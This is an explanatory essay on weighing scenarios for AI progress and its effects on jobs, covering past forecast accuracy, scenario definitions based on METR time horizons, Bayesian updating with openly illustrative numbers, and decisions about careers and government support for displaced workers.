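Forecasts about mathematics also missed. In the late summer of 2025, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2027, and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Some gave low estimates because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so they may have been less wrong about AI than their estimates imply. Others said that current models could not do creative mathematics at all. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*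 (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question requires the AI to work independently, which would exclude a proof that a mathematician guided.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also greatly overestimated progress in two climate technologies. For example, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Capturing carbon requires someone to pay for and build physical plants, whereas an AI test score can rise as soon as a lab trains a better model.

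A separate survey asked 421 forecasters to predict AI progress in 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that they predicted AI's test results well but were less accurate about its effects on the world.

| | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
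| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of the people who most overestimated public concern had expected AI's effects on jobs to alarm voters. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

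The boldest predictions about jobs come from company leaders. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026 and has hardly moved since his prediction, even though AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. The period he gave still has several years left.

A professional superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects self-driving cars to spread almost everywhere eventually, but only city by city, as companies deal with one set of regulations after another. The revenue figures are the main evidence against expecting AI in general to spread this slowly, since customers' spending grew about twice as much as even these enthusiasts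 predicted. But a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work or cuts staff, so revenue could keep beating forecasts while job losses keep arriving later than predicted or not at all.

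## How to weigh the scenarios

Most published probabilities predate the evidence from late 2026, and few cover both AI progress and its effect on work, so people making decisions have to do some of the weighing themselves. One way is to define the scenarios, give each a starting weight, adjust the weights as evidence arrives, estimate how workers would fare in each scenario, then compare the options. Every step involves guesses, so it helps to know which ones would change which option looks best.

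### Defining the scenarios

The probabilities of a set of scenarios should add up to 100% only if exactly one of them will happen, and most published scenarios don't meet that condition. GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another. Hobbs and colleagues say that their four scenarios for the OECD don't cover every plausible case. Karger and colleagues told respondents that AI might progress slowly in some areas and rapidly in others, and asked which scenario would match best overall. This method puts every future into one of three groups, but people could easily disagree about which group fits a world where AI proves famous theorems and still can't do most housework.

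A forecaster can avoid the overlap by assigning each scenario a separate range of one quantity, measured from a stated date. For example, the scenarios could be defined by how many times METR's 50% time horizon doubles between December 2026 and December 2030, starting from 40 hours, or one working week.

| Scenario | Doublings in four years | Average time per doubling | Time horizon at the end of 2030 |
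|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Fewer than 4 | More than 12 months | Less than about four months of work |
| Moderate | 4 to 8 | 6 to 12 months | About four months to five years |
| Rapid | More than 8 | Less than 6 months | More than about five years |

Every possible outcome belongs in exactly one row of the table. A complete stall counts as slow, and so does a year of fast progress followed by a stall. The labels depend a lot on the starting point. Horizons seem to have doubled about every five months during 2026, so "rapid" here only means that the recent pace continues.

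However, nobody can time people on tasks that take five years, and the horizon is measured almost entirely on software tasks. Two paths can also end in the same row but affect workers very differently. Three doublings in 2027 followed by a stall would leave workers much less time to adjust than three doublings spread over four years.

No survey has collected probabilities for scenarios like these, so the example below uses the three scenarios from Karger and colleagues, whose boundaries are vaguer.

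### Starting weights

The simplest way to set a starting weight is to ask how long a trend has already lasted. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random point in its life, so that being 10% of the way through is as likely as being 90% of the way through. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more if the observer is no further than T/(T + t) of the way through it. Therefore:

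probability of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t)

This is a version of Lindy's law, which the 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies to AI. The essay dates the era of scaling from 2019, which gives an even chance that the trend lasts seven more years and a 22% chance (2/9) that it ends within two. The probability that it lasts to the end of 2030 is 7/11, or about 64%.

The essay recommends the rule mainly to guard against declaring a trend over too early. United Nations demographers have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a levelling-off, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

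*Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, instead fits an S-curve to the same METR measurements and finds that the inflection point, after which gains get smaller, has already passed. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in the reported horizon from about 12 hours in February 2026 to about 40 in November, a bigger gain in hours than in all previous years combined. But the paper is persuasive on its stated aim, which is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own.

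The persistence rule is fragile too, because the answer depends on which trend one picks.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of lasting to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, about 2010 | 16 | 80% |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 | 69% |
| Scaling, 2019 | 7 | 64% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 33% |

The rule can also be used to estimate when a new method will arrive. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years. The same formula gives a 4/13, or 31%, chance by the end of 2030. Even someone who is sure that current methods will stall should therefore allow almost a one-in-three chance that a replacement arrives by then.

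The main objection to the rule is that it ignores what people know about the inputs. It gives a 54% chance that the trend since 2019 lasts to the end of 2032. But if computing power kept growing fourfold a year, its annual cost would exceed the world economy by 2032. Progress may not slow, because better algorithms could keep capabilities growing on less computing power, but someone who has studied the inputs shouldn't simply accept the 54%. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also says that a good model of the process beats the rule, and recommends the rule only for people without one.

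The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to ask how long a trend will last when it is most dramatic, which may be nearer its end than its middle.

The economists in the Karger survey gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%, and these estimates are a reasonable place to start. The combined 61% for moderate and rapid progress is close to the rule's 64%, though this is partly luck, since the trend could end in 2029 and still leave AI at the moderate level. The survey had no option for a stall, but its respondents knew something about chips and money and divided their probability among three scenarios instead of two.

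### Updating on evidence

To update the weights with Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives, we multiply each scenario's weight by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the scenario is true. We then divide each result by the sum of the results, so that the new weights add up to 100%.

The survey closed in February 2026, so its respondents couldn't have allowed for the two later observations used in the table. The share of freelance projects that AI completed on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 4% to 41%, and total employment in the United States stayed roughly flat. All the likelihoods are illustrative.

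| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Likelihood of a fast rise in completed projects | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New weight | 18% | 55% | 26% |
| Likelihood of flat total employment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New weight | 22% | 58% | 21% |

For rapid progress, the first calculation is 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.112. The three results add up to 0.425, and 0.112/0.425 is 26%. (Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

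The rise in completed projects nearly doubles the weight on rapid progress and halves the weight on slow progress. Flat employment changes the weights much less, because it is likely at this stage in all three scenarios.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, suggest it should change even less than the table implies. Their model, published by the Anthropic Institute, follows the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Almost all of the difference between these two cases appears after 2027, so quiet labour-market data in 2026 fit both.

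Flat employment would be much stronger evidence if observed in 2029. If its likelihoods under the three scenarios were by then 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, observing it would cut the weight on rapid progress from 26% to 5%.

This step is weak because somebody has to make up the likelihoods. A sceptic might say that AI companies were bound to train their models for freelance work once a public test existed, so a fast rise was fairly likely under every scenario. With likelihoods of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the first observation would raise the probability of rapid progress only from 14% to 18%. It is best to write the likelihoods down before seeing the result, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards.

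It is even easier to count the same evidence twice. Longer time horizons and more completed freelance projects both come largely from the same new models. Treating them as independent, and using 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for each, would raise the weight on rapid progress to 40%. The second observation should count only for what it adds to the first, which may be little.

### Adding a view about labour

The weights so far concern only what AI can do. Estimating people's prospects also requires the probability that human advantages persist in each scenario, and a definition of "human advantages persist". It could mean, for instance, that the typical full-time worker's pay, after inflation, is no lower at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026.

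The overall probability that human advantages persist is the sum, across scenarios, of each scenario's weight times the probability that they persist in it. The table compares two people who agree completely about the pace of AI. The probabilities for each scenario are again illustrative.

| | Slow (22%) | Moderate (58%) | Rapid (21%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about labour | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 75% |
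| Pessimist about labour | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |

With the survey's original weights, the totals would have been 80% and 60%. The updating in the previous step therefore moved the optimist by five points and the pessimist by ten, while their different views about labour put them 25 points apart. The Karger survey showed the same imbalance among economists. Someone who follows new models but never asks what makes human work valuable may be improving only the less important part of the forecast.

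Some real conditional forecasts can be compared with these invented ones. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' median forecasts for labour-force participation in 2050 as 59.2% after slow progress, 57% after moderate progress and 55% after rapid progress. Averaging these gives 57.6% with the original weights and 57.1% with the updated ones. Averaging medians is a rough method, but the gap is so small that the choice of weights hardly matters. On this measure, the economists are much closer to the optimist than to the pessimist.

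Participation doesn't measure pay, though, and an average can hide opposite results for different workers. In the extreme case that Korinek and colleagues model, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. An accountant and an electrician would disagree about whether human advantages had lasted. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so it probably overstates the electrician's prospects, especially after 2030.

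This step also overlaps with the last one. If employment were still flat in 2029, AI might have progressed slowly, or firms might have been slow to adopt it despite rapid progress. Tests of AI systems could show which. If they showed rapid progress, flat employment would be a reason to raise the pessimist's 0.1, but only weak evidence about the pace of AI.

### Making a decision

The most likely scenario is often the wrong one to plan for. Suppose a school-leaver can spend six years training for a desk profession or two years on a practical course in health care. The table gives invented lifetime gains for each choice, compared with starting work at once. In the first row, the desk profession no longer pays more than other work, so training for it loses six years of pay at $50,000 a year plus $100,000 in fees.

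| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Average, updated weights | Average, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year training | $300,000 | $200,000 | −$400,000 | $98,000 | $155,000 |
| Two-year course | $120,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $112,000 | $114,000 |

With the updated weights, the long training is better in the two scenarios that together have a 79% chance, but the short course is better on average because the long training loses so much in the rapid scenario. With the survey's original 14% for rapid progress, the long training is clearly better on average. The short course becomes the better choice when the probability of rapid progress passes about 18%.

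Averages also understate the case for caution. A government can average its results over millions of people, but a student has only one career, and losing $400,000 hurts more than gaining $300,000 helps. Choosing the short course is also easier to reverse, because a student can still apply for the long training afterwards but can't get back six years spent on it.

Waiting may be better than either. If the student could learn which scenario was coming before choosing, the average gain would be $197,000, or $85,000 more than the best choice available now. Waiting is therefore worth up to $85,000 if it settles the question, and much less if it only shifts the weights by a few points. The student would probably learn little from 2027 employment figures, if Korinek and colleagues are right about the timing, but could learn much more from tests of whether AI can do the profession's actual work.

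A career also lasts far beyond 2030. Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected slow progress until 2030 but still thought AI would match or surpass people at most cognitive work in later decades. A 20-year-old student who considers only the period to 2030 ignores most of the years in which their training needs to be useful.

Governments face the same problem when they plan for displaced workers. Sarma and colleagues point out that support for workers, unlike measures against dangerous AI systems, can wait until effects such as job losses or falling wages are visible. But governments have to start building the means of delivering that support earlier, because setting up retraining programmes, portable benefits and better unemployment insurance takes years of legislation and administrative work.

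Suppose it costs $5 billion to build a system that can quickly find, pay and retrain people who lose their jobs. Suppose also that having it ready would prevent $100 billion of losses in the rapid scenario and make no difference in the others. The system is then worth building if the chance of rapid progress is above 5%, which is well below the economists' 14%. Paying about 270 million American adults a basic income of $1,000 a month from the start would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. If AI progressed slowly, most of that money would go to people whose jobs were never at risk. A government that had built the payment system could start such payments later if it needed to.

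The best kind of support also differs between scenarios. Karger and colleagues found that 71.8% of economists supported retraining. If progress was rapid, they expected retraining to raise participation by one percentage point in 2030, which would offset less than a third of the 3.5-point fall they expected rapid progress to cause. An older American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade did better. A study that Karger and colleagues cite found that it shortened unemployment by about four months and raised total earnings by more than $18,000 a person. But those workers could move into jobs that still existed. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly automates a wide range of cognitive work, there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

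Income support, by contrast, makes more sense if work becomes scarce. Only 37.4% of the economists favoured a universal basic income, which they expected to lower labour-force participation by two percentage points. That drop would do serious harm if employers were short of staff, but much less if there were too little work to go round.

A government that waits needs to decide in advance what would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting clear triggers for a review, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. At a 50% success rate, the leading models may be only one or two doublings in task length away from that. Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that set off a policy automatically, because AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable and people argued each time about what they meant. This is a good reason not to tie benefits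 to a test of AI, but a weaker one against triggers based on unemployment, which statisticians measure every month. American states already extend unemployment benefits when the rate passes a set level.

Large losses in unlikely scenarios can also mislead a planner. If the loss in the rapid scenario were $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, almost any spending would look justified, even if the scenario had a tiny probability. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to the argument that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much. Money and attention devoted to a remote scenario aren't available for present problems, and badly designed rules could hold back useful technology without anyone being able to measure the loss.

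### Whether to give probabilities at all

The OECD and the UK government declined to say how likely their scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios and that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. GO-Science argues that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve it. Korinek and colleagues also leave out probabilities, because they want to compare the consequences of different assumptions, not predict which are right.

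This view has considerable merit. A figure like 21% looks like a measurement, even when it comes from six invented likelihoods. Officials who hear that a scenario has a 14% chance may stop preparing for it. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a war over Taiwan, which defence staff plan for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also observe that a decision-maker can't learn from a probability alone whether a given policy would change it. GO-Science's scenarios assume that the British government does nothing, so a probability for one of them would leave out what ministers might do to prevent it.

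A choice between costly options implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. A finance ministry that refuses to spend $5 billion to avoid a $100 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 5%. If it states that figure, others can challenge it.

Without weights, readers also have to supply their own, and many will treat the scenarios as equally likely. That would give take-off, one of the five British scenarios, a 20% chance, and acceleration, one of the OECD's four, a 25% chance. Nobody has argued for either figure, and the OECD's own experts mostly expected one of the middle two scenarios.

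Evidence can help us weigh the scenarios. The OECD's stalling scenario was plausible in October 2025, but a year of measurements has ruled out its figures for software.

Some methods of choosing don't need probabilities, but they have their own drawbacks. One is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what one gets and the best one could have had. For the school-leaver, the largest regret is $480,000 with the long training and $180,000 with the short course, so this rule favours the short course. It would still do so if the chance of rapid progress were one in a million, which is hard to defend.

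A more useful compromise is to work out the probability at which the decision changes, then ask only whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower. The threshold for the payment system is 5%, so people who put the probability of rapid progress at 14% and at 40% can agree to build it without settling their disagreement. The threshold for the school-leaver is about 18%, and the weights in the example ranged from 14% to 26% depending on which evidence they included. Calculation can't reliably settle a choice that close, so the student would do better to look for a first year of study that counts towards both careers.
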